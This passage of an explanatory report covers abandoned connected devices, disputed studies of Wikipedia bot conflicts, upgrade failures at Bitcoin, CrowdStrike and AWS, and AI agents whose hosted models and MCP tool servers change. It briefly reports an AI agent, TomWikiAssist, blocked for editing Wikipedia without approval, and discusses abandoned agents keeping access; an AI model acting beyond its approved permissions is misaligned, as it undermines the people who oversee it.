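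A second objection is that end dates turn working devices into waste. Neither the British nor the European law makes a device stop working when support ends. A camera can still record to a disk at home if its owner blocks its internet connection. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because Kimwolf reached devices that a home network would normally protect. An old router can't be kept in use this way, since its purpose is to connect to the internet. Short support periods probably cause more waste than published end dates do, because once a maker stops fixing a sealed device, even a careful owner usually has to replace it.

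It is also true that the Act's main duties do not cover products sold before December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. A simple model shows how long those products could matter. Suppose sales are steady and every device has the same chance of being thrown away each year, with an average life of *L* years. The share of devices in use that are more than *S* years old is then

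exp(−S/L)

If the average device life *L* is eight years, a five-year support period leaves 54 percent of the devices in use without support, and an eight-year period leaves 37 percent. The same formula gives the share of today's devices still in use after *S* years, which is 29 percent after ten. Real devices wear out as they age, so the true figures for long periods are probably lower.

Laws can still cover old devices by making someone other than the maker responsible for them. The CISA directive makes owners responsible. Germany made network operators refit inverters that people had bought years earlier, and Telefónica Colombia's experience suggests that internet providers can clean up infected devices on their networks. The EU's reporting duties also cover products already on the market, but reporting alone does not fix them.

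### What AI agents share with abandoned devices

An abandoned AI agent, like an old camera, can keep its access. The incentives are also similar, because an owner who has forgotten an agent will not pay to prevent harm to other people. An agent with a current model can also resemble the cameras that run Boa if it relies on a tool that nobody maintains.

Many agents are easier to shut down than an abandoned camera because they use a model on a provider's computers and pay for each use. The provider can see the activity and cut it off, and the agent may stop when a payment card expires. A camera costs almost nothing to run once someone has bought it, and no supplier has to approve its continued use. The same is true of an agent that runs a freely downloadable model on its owner's machine, and a dormant agent may cost nothing until something wakes it. Access that expires unless someone renews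 it would cover both kinds of agent.

Botnets are weak evidence about accidental failures, because attackers searched for the devices, infected them and chose which websites to flood. The floods did not result from incompatibilities between old and new versions.

A small number of neglected programs matters more when an attacker can search for them than when other agents meet them by chance. Suppose 1 percent of a million agents have a serious flaw. An attacker who can test them all will find about 10,000. An agent without the flaw that deals with ten others at random has about a 10 percent chance of meeting a flawed one, and the meeting may do no harm.

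## Wikipedia's bots and the dispute over whether they fought, 2001 to 2017

Wikipedia's bots give better evidence than botnets about what happens when independently owned programs interact by accident, because no attacker directs them. Volunteers have run bots on Wikipedia since 2002. A bot edits pages from its own account and mostly does routine jobs, such as repairing links or removing vandalism. Its owner writes it to suit the rules of the time, and it may then run for years on pages that other people's bots also edit. In 2014 bots made about 15 percent of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions, and anyone can download the edit records.

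In 2017 two research teams used these records to study whether bots fight one another. One concluded that bots built to be helpful had undone each other's work for years, and the other that nearly all of this was routine upkeep. They disagreed mainly about how to interpret a revert, an edit that restores an earlier version of a page.

### Ten years of reverts

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from January 2001 until 2010 or, for some editions, 2011. The study started with 6,627 accounts that looked like bots and kept 1,549 after checking who owned each one.

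To find reverts, the researchers computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the page's whole text, after every edit. If two versions had the same hash, the later edit had restored the earlier text. They counted whoever made the first edit after the earlier version as the one reverted. They excluded cases where a bot or its owner reverted the bot's own edits, and merged bots with the same owner.

On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years, while each human editor reverted other humans an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German. Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out that bots make far more edits than people do, and that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts.

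Reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years. Bots tended to revert each other back and forth, whereas a human editor who reverted another was usually not reverted in return. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots could end up in "continuous disagreement" because their owners worked separately and had no formal way to coordinate.

They also found that bots that maintained links between language editions made most of the reverts. The articles that bots reverted most were much the same in every language, and included those on Estonia, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger. The links between editions moved to a shared database in 2013, so the researchers believed the conflict had already ended.

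### One redirect, edit by edit

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that there had been much conflict between the bots. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it, which helped them interpret the records but may also have made them more inclined to defend Wikipedia. They began with examples that the first team had given to journalists, including one about two bots and the article on Japan–United States relations.

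When an editor renames an article, the old title becomes a redirect, a one-line page that sends readers to the new title. If someone renames the article again, the oldest title leads to another redirect instead of the article. Many bots fix these "double redirects" by pointing the oldest title straight at the article.

Editors had changed the punctuation between "Japan" and "United States" in the article's title from a hyphen to a long dash, and then to a long dash with spaces around it. The table tracks the page left behind at the original title with the hyphen.

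| Date | Who acted | What they did | Where the hyphen page then pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | A human editor | Renamed the article to use a dash | Dash title |
| 15 February 2009 | A second human editor | Renamed it to use a spaced dash | Dash title, now a double redirect |
| Less than five hours later | Xqbot | Fixed the double redirect | Spaced-dash title |
| Later in 2009 | A third human editor | Renamed the article back to the dash | Spaced-dash title, again a double redirect |
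| After that rename | DarknessBot | Fixed the double redirect | Dash title |

DarknessBot's edit restored exactly the text that the hyphen page had before Xqbot's edit, so the first study's method counts it as one bot reverting another after several months. The record of renames shows that both bots did the same job correctly after people changed the article's title. The second and third renames do not appear in the hyphen page's history, because editors made them on the article itself, so anyone who reads only that history sees two bots that seem to disagree about where the page should point.

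Both bots ran the same code, from a free toolkit called pywikibot, and worked as intended, so neither version skew nor neglect can explain their apparent fight.

The number of reverts also depended on chance. After the last rename, DarknessBot fixed 25 old titles within a few minutes, and each fix was recorded as a revert. If the same bot had made both rounds of repairs, the first study would have counted none of these reverts, because it left out self-reverts.

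### How much of it was conflict

Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions up to the end of 2016, of which 561,936 were on articles. Most bots describe each edit in a short summary, so the researchers wrote more than 60 text patterns to sort the reverts by purpose. They checked random samples from each group by hand and kept adding patterns until few reverts remained unsorted.

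Double redirects and links between languages made up 95.8 percent of the reverts on articles. Much of the rest was also planned. For example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires.

About 3.5 percent of the reverts were known fights, had the word "revert" in their summary, or did not fit any pattern, so Geiger and Halfaker put the share of real conflict at no more than 4 percent. For a closer estimate, they counted only the reverts in these three groups that came within 180 days of the original edit and were part of a repeated exchange between two bots on one page. There were 3,007 of these, or about 0.5 percent of the total.

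The lower figure of 0.5 percent depends partly on judgment. Across all groups, about 30,600 reverts were both quick enough and part of a repeated exchange, and Geiger and Halfaker judged nine-tenths of them to be upkeep. Most of those involved links between languages, where Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected that different naming rules had brought bots into conflict. If some of those reverts were conflicts, 0.5 percent is too low, but counting all 30,600 as conflict would raise the share only to about 5.5 percent.

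Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots often answered each other's reverts, but Geiger and Halfaker found that the reverted bot did not respond in 93.9 percent of cases. The results differ largely because Tsvetkova's team followed each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each article separately.

If two bots fix double redirects and each is equally likely to reach a page first, over the years each will revert the other about equally often, but on different pages. In a list of 20 such reverts in date order, the bot doing the reverting would change from one revert to the next about half the time, and the two bots' totals would differ by three or four on average. By the first study's measures, this would be a fairly balanced exchange, although neither bot responded to the other.

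### The fights that did happen

Geiger and Halfaker found several real fights between bots, but a mismatch like version skew caused only one of the three clearest. On 20 August 2009, editors decided to rename a category of Super Nintendo games. An administrator told a bot called Cydebot to move the articles to the new category but forgot to update the page that another bot, RussBot, used to find the correct name. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. The bots would have agreed if both had used the same name, old or new. RussBot's owner was watching closely and soon fixed the page.

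Mathbot and FrescoBot had incompatible rules. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematics articles and wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice. FrescoBot shortened such links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, when someone raised the problem and Mathbot's owner fixed it. Both bots worked as programmed, and updating them on the same day would not have helped without a change to one of the rules.

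The most intense fight came from a bug in Cyberbot II. In July 2016 the bot was supposed to add links to archived copies of sources that had disappeared from the web, but it deleted part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the references, and Cyberbot II damaged them again. The two bots made 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 on one page in four days. Without AnomieBOT's repairs, there would have been no fight to notice, and the references would have stayed broken.

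Wikipedia's editors had already found and settled every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined. The study did not count conflicts by cause, so it cannot show how often outdated instructions caused them.

### Links move to a shared database

Until 2013, every Wikipedia article stored the links to its counterparts in other languages in its own text. If 50 editions had an article on Japan, each stored links to the other 49, for a total of 2,450. When one edition renamed its article, bots had to correct the link on the other 49 pages.

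Wikidata, a shared database, replaced these lists with one central record for each topic, so a rename now needs one correction instead of 49. Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikipedia's German support organisation, proposed that his bot, Addbot, delete the old links from English Wikipedia after checking that Wikidata already held them. The committee that reviews bots approved the job within two days, and Addbot did most of the work in March 2013.

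Each deletion could count as a revert of the bot that had added the links. Reverts between bots on English articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016. The number therefore peaked while editors were removing the main source of these reverts, and anyone using it to measure conflict would have mistaken the repair for the worst conflict so far. The peak also complicates the comparison between the studies, because about 41 percent of Geiger and Halfaker's English article reverts came from 2013. The share of real conflict in the first study's period may therefore have been higher than Geiger and Halfaker's overall estimate.

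### Approval, owners and stop buttons

English Wikipedia had formal ways to settle such problems. Its bot policy requires bot owners to get approval for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, usually after a supervised trial. The bot's page must name its owner, who has to answer complaints and repair any damage. In March 2026 editors blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without this approval, according to Gizmodo.

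Many bots have a stop button. Administrators can turn off the vandalism-fighting bot ClueBot NG, for example, by changing one page to "False", according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. They can also block any bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task.

Wikipedia approves a bot for a task, not for a particular version of its code. Owners can make small changes without another review, and the policy encourages most of them to publish their code but does not require it. An approved bot can therefore receive a faulty update.

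The rule on inactive bots also has a gap, because a bot loses its approval only if both it and its owner have done nothing on Wikipedia for two years. If a bot keeps editing after its owner has left, other editors have to notice it and ask an administrator to block it.

### When ClueBot NG stopped

Blocking a bot can also do harm if others depend on its work. ClueBot NG's developers estimate that it catches about 40 percent of vandalism while wrongly flagging no more than 0.1 percent of good edits. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) studied what happened during these outages.

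The average time before someone reverted a bad edit almost doubled, though people and other tools eventually did the work. Vandalism stayed up longer, but a smaller share of edits were reverted during the gaps, so treating reverts as a sign of trouble would have wrongly suggested that Wikipedia was improving.

ClueBot NG also had a problem unrelated to fighting. The bot learns to recognise vandalism from past edits that people have labelled. Its developers discovered that the program that collected these edits produced slightly different data from the program that supplied live ones. They thought the mismatch might be making the bot much less effective, and it worked much better after they fixed the mismatch and retrained it.

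### Reverts as a warning sign

By Geiger and Halfaker's closer estimate, an alarm triggered by every revert between bots would correctly identify a conflict about once in 200 times. If limited to repeated exchanges with delays under 180 days, it would be correct about once in ten. Knowing each bot's purpose helped most, and Wikipedia's edit summaries and approval requests often gave it. But summaries can be wrong, as when Cyberbot II kept reporting that it was rescuing sources while it deleted them.

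Reverts by people can be a better sign of a problem than reverts by bots, because people can see whether an edit makes sense. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane studied four bots' edits from January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. They did find a malfunction in RonBot, which had put many football players in a category for players with no listed position, although most of their articles gave one. Editors reverted the changes and reported the bot, and its owner was working on a repair two or three days later. RonBot went out of service after its owner died.

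The original interpretation has persisted. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) attributes reverts between bots mainly to differing instructions and says they can continue indefinitely. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes a news story that repeats the first study's account of the "fights". Anyone who counts entries in such a database to measure how often automated agents clash could therefore count routine repairs as failures.

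## Updating everything at once or in stages: Bitcoin 2013, CrowdStrike 2024, Amazon 2025

When the owner of a Wikipedia bot installs a bad update, one bot misbehaves and an administrator can block it. An organisation that runs thousands of copies of a program risks more, and must choose how fast to update them. If it updates every copy at once, a fault in the new version affects all of them. In a staged rollout, engineers may notice the fault while only a few copies have it, but old and new versions must work together until the rollout ends.

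A slower rollout exposes fewer copies to a faulty update but leaves different versions running together for longer. Suppose copies update at a steady rate over *R* hours and interact at random. When a share *p* has updated, two random copies run different versions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which averages one third over the rollout. If engineers need *d* hours to notice a fault in the new version and stop the rollout, the fault reaches a share *d*/*R* of the copies. Doubling *R* halves that share but doubles the time during which versions mix.

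### What goes wrong during upgrades

Zhang and colleagues studied 123 upgrade failures in eight open-source systems that spread data or work over many machines. The database Cassandra and the file system HDFS accounted for 82 of the failures. The researchers searched developers' public bug lists for the word "upgrade", and at least two people analysed each failure.

Interactions between old and new versions caused 63 percent of the failures. In another 33 percent, the upgrade procedure interfered with normal work. For example, a program writing to HDFS waits 30 seconds for a machine that is restarting. An upgrade usually takes longer, so the program permanently marks a healthy machine as bad. Wrong settings and incompatible software libraries caused the rest.

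Updating every machine at once would not have prevented most of these failures. About 57 percent could occur even if operators shut down the whole system and restarted it on the new version, because the new version still has to read files that the old one wrote. Stored data accounted for 60 percent of the mismatches between versions, and messages between machines for 40 percent.

About two thirds of the mismatches concerned the form of the data. HDFS developers once added a new kind of storage in the middle of a numbered list, which moved every later kind up by one, so old and new copies of the software used the same number for different kinds of storage. The other third concerned the meaning of the data, and version numbers did not always prevent these mismatches. One HDFS release labelled its files as format 31 but did not compress them. Later programs expected any format above 24 to be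 compressed, so they could not read the files. Zhang and colleagues recommend linking each version number to an explicit list of the features it supports.

These failures are rare but severe. In an earlier random sample of 198 failures in similar systems, only seven were upgrade failures. Yet 67 percent of the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied affected all or most users, compared with 24 percent of failures in general. Their sample leaves out companies' private systems, and probably many cases where users went back to the old version without reporting a bug. The 63 percent is therefore a share of reported upgrade failures and doesn't measure how often upgrades fail.

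None of the failures needed more than three machines to reproduce, and nearly 90 percent happened every time, given the right versions and operations. Zhang and colleagues built a tool, DUPTester, that simulates three machines on one computer. For each pair of versions, it tries a full shutdown and restart, a gradual upgrade, and the addition of new machines to an old group. It runs the developers' existing tests as the workload and looks for crashes and error messages. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, but reproduced only five of 15 known ones, largely because the existing tests did not cover the necessary operations.

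Their other tool, DUPChecker, compares the data formats that two versions declare, without running any software, and flags dangerous changes, such as a new required field that older programs do not supply. It found 878 incompatibilities in seven systems. Similar free checkers already existed, but the developers of these systems had not used them.

*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of good tests by generating random operations. An upgrade can take minutes, so the program cannot run one after every test. It gives priority to tests that leave unusual data on disk in a format that changed between versions. It found 15 previously unknown format bugs in the latest stable releases of Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase. All these tools need copies of both versions, which the owner of an AI agent usually cannot get for another company's agent.

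### Bitcoin splits in two, March 2013

No operator can shut down Bitcoin and restart it on a new version. Thousands of computers keep copies of its ledger, and participants called miners add a new block of payments about every ten minutes. The software on each computer checks every block and rejects any that break the rules. If miners produce competing chains of blocks, the software follows the valid chain that took the most computing work to produce.

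In early 2013, Bitcoin versions before 0.8 had an unintended limit on the blocks they could accept. They used a database called Berkeley DB, which locks each part of the data before changing it so that two changes cannot collide. *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) reports that the developers had set the maximum number of locks too low for some valid blocks. They had successfully tested blocks of the largest permitted size, but nobody had realized that a smaller block might need more locks. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013) gives the limit as 10,000 locks, with two for each update, so a block that affected more than 5,000 transactions could fail. Version 0.8 switched to another database, which removed the limit.

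On 11 March a miner produced a block that needed too many locks. Version 0.8 accepted it but many older copies rejected it, and the miners on each side began to build separate chains. About 60 percent of the mining power was running 0.8, so the 0.8 chain grew faster. The older copies would have kept rejecting that chain however long it became.

At 00:18 UTC, Wuille (2013) emailed other developers that the immediate solution was to upgrade to 0.8 or raise the lock limit manually. Forty-three minutes later, he advised miners to go back to 0.7 because he had realised that every version would accept the old chain, but only 0.8 would accept the new one. If the old chain gained more work than the new one, copies of 0.8 would switch to it automatically.

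Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* reconstructs the decision from the developers' chat log. BTC Guild, a pool that combined many miners' machines, had between 20 and 30 percent of all mining power and offered to downgrade. If its share was 25 percent, its downgrade turned a 60–40 majority for the new chain into a 65–35 majority for the old one. Other pools followed. The new chain had led by as many as 13 blocks, but the old chain caught up by adding 16 while the new one added three.

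Early reports said the split lasted about six hours. LearnBitcoin's *BIP 50* reports 7 hours and 41 minutes, counted from the block that caused the split, and 25 abandoned blocks. Miners lost about $26,000 in rewards. One user also spent the same $10,000 twice to test whether it was possible.

An automatic warning could have made the split worse. Copies of 0.7 detected a problem and displayed a warning that users might need to upgrade. At least one user upgraded while the developers were trying to move miners back to 0.7. The developers had to broadcast an alert to tell people to stop mining on 0.8.

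This was version skew, since a network running only 0.8 would have accepted the block. But Andresen points out that even a network running only 0.7.2 could have split, because the number of locks a block needed depended on how each computer had arranged its database file. Going back to the old version worked because every copy of the software could still use the old chain. At Knight Capital, going back spread the failure because orders kept arriving for the new version.

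The lasting fix kept old and new versions compatible for a fixed period. Under the plan in Andresen's *Fixes for 0.8.1 release* (2013), version 0.8.1 rejected any block that touched more than 4,500 transactions, a limit that old copies could probably handle. Until the restriction ended on 15 May, the developers sent alerts telling users of older versions to upgrade or raise their lock limit. On 16 August the network accepted a block that copies whose users had done neither could not process, and those copies dropped out.

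Bitcoin Magazine argued that Bitcoin would have survived if the developers had done nothing, and that users of version 0.7 would eventually have upgraded. The Princeton account argues that the split would have lasted for days in that case, because many miners left their machines unattended and others ran customised software. Some miners might have kept the old chain going for profit. The Princeton account seems more convincing on how long the split would have lasted, though nobody can test it. Coordination was unusually easy because a small number of pools and mining companies controlled more than 70 percent of the mining power, and owners of AI agents may have no such group to contact.

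### CrowdStrike's missing value, July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, could send an update to all its customers within minutes. Its Falcon sensor watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated its sensor. The company released new versions of the sensor program first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released content files, which told the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for, all at once so that machines could recognise new attack methods quickly. Customers could not delay these files, even if they held back the sensor program.

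In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect misuse of the channels that Windows programs use to communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this version was faulty because the new feature's definition listed 21 fields that a content file could use, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

For almost five months this did no harm, because every test and every content file had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file with a specific pattern in that field. CrowdStrike's Content Validator checked the file against the definition, which listed 21 values as available, and passed it. When sensors tried to read value 21, they read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

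CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected only machines that had not yet received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services. Ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99 percent of its usual level.

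If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of those machines and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Even one test machine would probably have revealed the fault, because the crash occurred the next time Windows reported activity on one of these channels. CrowdStrike now tests each new set of patterns in the program that reads it, releases it in stages and lets customers delay it. The sensor now also checks the length of the list before reading from it.

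Han and colleagues count the CrowdStrike outage as a format mismatch during an upgrade, but the format definition and the code that disagreed with it belonged to the same feature in the same sensor release. A new computer with the latest sensor and the latest file would have crashed too, so under Zhang and colleagues' definition this was an ordinary bug. Computers with sensors older than 7.11 were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines.

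The sensor's own staged rollout had not revealed the fault, since nothing used field 21 at the time. A staged rollout reveals a fault only if the first machines meet the conditions that trigger it. Pinning an older sensor version did not keep the sensor's behaviour fixed, because the pin did not cover the content files, which continued to change.

### Amazon's empty address record, October 2025

Amazon's cloud outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began when up-to-date automation acted on old information. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many of the company's other services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory, which lists the machines ready to receive requests.

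That list changes often, so Amazon automated it. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines to list. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They work independently in separate groups of data centres so that a failure in one place does not stop the updates. On 19 October two of them interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
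2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every record.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
4. The fast Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deleted very old plans, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put into use. The record lost all its addresses.

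The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 am Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after they disappeared.

AWS does not report any difference in software version between the Enactors. Three identical, well-maintained copies could therefore have failed in the same way, and a faster or slower software rollout would have made no difference. The cause was a stale check, as with the purchasing agent that confirms its spending limit only at the start of a long negotiation. If the slow Enactor had compared the plans' ages in the same step as each write, it would have rejected its own plan.

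The outage lasted another 12 hours because other services could not recover cleanly.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's addresses disappear. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers can no longer complete its regular checks, and its leases on the servers begin to expire |
| 2:25 am | The addresses return. The manager tries to renew a huge number of leases, but the attempts time out and rejoin the queue |
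| 4:14 am | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting parts of the manager |
| 5:28 am | All leases are valid again. New virtual machines start, but a backlog delays their network settings |
| 5:30 am | Some load balancers, which share traffic among machines, begin to have connection errors |
| 9:36 am | Engineers stop the load balancers from automatically removing capacity |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
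| 2:20 pm | AWS marks the end of the event |

Two of these failures were feedback loops. In one, each lease renewal that timed out created more work, which slowed the next renewals. In the other, the load balancers' health checks alternated between failing and passing on new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. The changing results overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays caused the load balancers to remove working capacity.

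Separation by region limited the damage, because customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could still use those copies. But some customers of Amazon's Redshift database could not log in anywhere, because Redshift relied on a service in the affected region. Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed checks, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long.

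### When speed helps and when delay helps

The case for updating everything promptly is strongest when the old version has a known flaw, because attackers can exploit it on every machine that hasn't been updated. This was why CrowdStrike sent content files to all machines at once. Prompt updating also shortens the time when different versions run together. Some of the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied lasted only until every machine ran the same version. Prompt updating also leaves fewer versions in use, so developers have fewer combinations to test. Five versions make ten possible pairs, and ten versions make 45.

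The reason to update in stages and run different programs is that software may contain faults nobody has found yet. A staged rollout can catch a fault in the new version before it spreads, and a mixture of programs limits how many copies any one fault can reach. After the Bitcoin split, Bitcoin Magazine argued for several independently written versions of the software. It said that if there had been five, a faulty one would have split off with only a small share of the network.

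But diversity does not reduce the average damage. Suppose each program has the same small chance *q* of a serious fault in a given year. If everyone runs one program, the expected share of users affected is *q*. With five equally popular programs, a fault is about five times as likely but affects one fifth of the users, so the expected share is still *q*. Diversity helps if losing the whole network is more than five times as bad as losing a fifth of it, which seems likely for a payment system or a hospital's computers. However, independently written programs can disagree in ways that copies of one program would not. Mike Hearn, who wrote an alternative Bitcoin program, warned that such disagreements could split the currency. Diversity can also stabilize power grids and other feedback loops, but only under narrow conditions.

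The simple rollout model can combine these costs. Let *A* be the expected damage if a fault in the new version reached every copy. Let *B* be the expected damage per hour if all exchanges were between different versions, and *C* the expected damage per hour from attacks if no copy had the update. On average, half the copies lack the update during the rollout, so the total expected cost is

*Ad*/*R* + *BR*/3 + *CR*/2

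which is lowest when

*R* = √(*Ad* / (*B*/3 + *C*/2))

The table assumes that *A* is $1 million and *B* is $3,000 an hour.

| Time to notice a fault (*d*) | Best rollout length, no attacks | Best rollout length, attacks cost $20,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 hours | 155 hours | 47 hours |

The dollar amounts are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. An urgent security fix justifies a faster rollout, though seldom an instant one. Better monitoring shortens *d*, so the rollout can be both faster and safer. If developers make the new version compatible with the old, as they did with Bitcoin 0.8.1, *B* falls and they can roll it out more slowly.

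The model fails when a fault stays hidden until after the rollout. CrowdStrike's sensor carried its fault for 142 days before a content file triggered it, and Amazon's fault appeared only through an unlikely coincidence of timing. No practical rollout would have been slow enough to catch either. Protecting against such faults requires safeguards that work regardless of version, such as checking a list's length before reading from it or rechecking a plan's age before using it.

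The model also assumes that one organisation chooses *R* and bears all three costs. When copies belong to different owners, each owner has a reason to let others install an update first. If they all wait a week, nobody finds the fault that week, and every copy still gets the faulty update at the same time.

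## AI agents built on models and tools that keep changing, 2023 to 2026

Owners of AI agents often have less choice about when their software changes than an owner who can wait a week before installing an update, because many agents run on a model that another company hosts and can replace. A dispute in 2023 showed how hard it can be to tell what such a replacement has changed.

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. Between the two versions, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether certain numbers were prime fell from 98 percent to 2 percent, and the share of its short programs that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

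The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon objected that both measures were misleading. Every number in the first test was prime. When they tried other numbers, they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". Many of the June programs failed only because GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test did not check whether the code itself was correct. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, this time from 84 to 51 percent, about what guessing would give.

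The criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 got worse at programming. But the formatting marks would still have broken any program that ran GPT-4's answers directly, however good the code was, so for such programs the change in style amounted to an interface change.

### Pinning a model only postpones the change

Customers can often pin an agent to a dated version of a model, as OpenAI's customers already could in 2023, but requests to that version fail once the provider retires it. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In September 2025 OpenAI set end dates six to twelve months ahead for a group of older GPT models.

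When a provider retires a model, an attentive owner has to choose a replacement and retest the agent. An abandoned agent may stop working, which could be the safest outcome. But if a service between the agent and the provider redirects its requests to a newer model, the agent keeps running on a model nobody has tested it with.

An agent's owner also can't go back to a retired model that only the provider could run, whereas Bitcoin's miners could return to version 0.7 because they still had copies of it. If an agent uses four hosted models and the providers retire each one after two years, its owner has to replace one every six months on average. Owners who run a downloadable model on their own machines avoid these forced changes, but they have to maintain it themselves.

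### How often tool servers change under the same name

Pinning an agent's model to one version does not stop its tools from changing, just as pinning CrowdStrike's sensor did not stop new content files from arriving. Many agents reach their tools through MCP servers, which anyone can list in a public registry. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the whole registry in August 2026. The registry contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest of which was only eleven months old.

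Of these servers, 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared each version with the next, checking the written description, the software packages that users install, and the web addresses of servers that run remotely. At least one of these changed in 51.1 percent of the servers, and 40.6 percent had at least one silent change, in which the server's identifiers stayed the same but its meaning or destination changed.

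| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers | Possible effect on an agent already using the server |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 36.4% | None, or the server now has a different purpose |
| Package added | 11.1% | Usually none |
| Remote address added | 10.4% | Usually none |
| Package withdrawn | 9.4% | A new installation may fail |
| Remote address withdrawn | 6.6% | Requests may fail |
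| Remote address moved to another host | 4.2% | Requests and data may go to a different computer |

The 40.6 percent is easy to misread because Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, whether the publisher corrected a spelling mistake or gave the server a new purpose. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description, and Kraishan did not separate harmless edits from important ones.

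The 370 servers that moved to another host under the same name are a smaller but more worrying group. Under MCP, an agent that already uses one of these servers gets no notice of the move. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but the registry cannot distinguish a change of hosting company from a takeover.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Many publishers were probably correcting a new listing rather than altering a tool that people already relied on. GitHub users can star projects they like, and the median server had one star, so many servers may have had hardly any users.

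The census also misses some of the most important changes, those to tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store the definitions for any version. A tool definition gives a tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts, and the model reads it to decide how to use the tool. One example is the change Kim and Kang found in GitHub's server, which made new repositories private by default instead of public. An agent can get the current definitions from the server itself, but it can compare them with earlier ones only if its owner saved those.

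### The link between silent changes and security problems

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest a security weakness. The most common serious finding was a server that might accept connections without checking who was calling. Among the 6,699 scanned servers with several versions, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding.

Odds are the number of cases with some feature divided by the number without it. Suppose 10 of every 100 servers without silent changes had a serious finding. Their odds would be 10/90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.96 gives odds of 0.33 for servers with silent changes, or about 25 in every 100. Those servers would be about two and a half times as likely to have a serious finding.

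This association doesn't show that silent changes cause weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that poorly organised publishers may produce both. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size of a server's code, and in a separate analysis servers with more files were much more likely to have a serious finding. It also doesn't adjust for the number of versions, although each new version gives the publisher another chance to rewrite the description.

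Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand, across all levels of severity, and judged 56 percent to be genuine. Correcting for false alarms reduced the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1 percent to about 7.6 percent.

The evidence on neglect is mixed. Of the servers that still offered an outdated type of connection called SSE, 44 percent had a serious finding, compared with 12 percent of those with a newer type. But servers whose code had changed in the past 180 days did no better than the others. The registry may be too young to test this well, since half of the projects had changed their code within about the previous 16 days.

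### What a new model picks up from the old one

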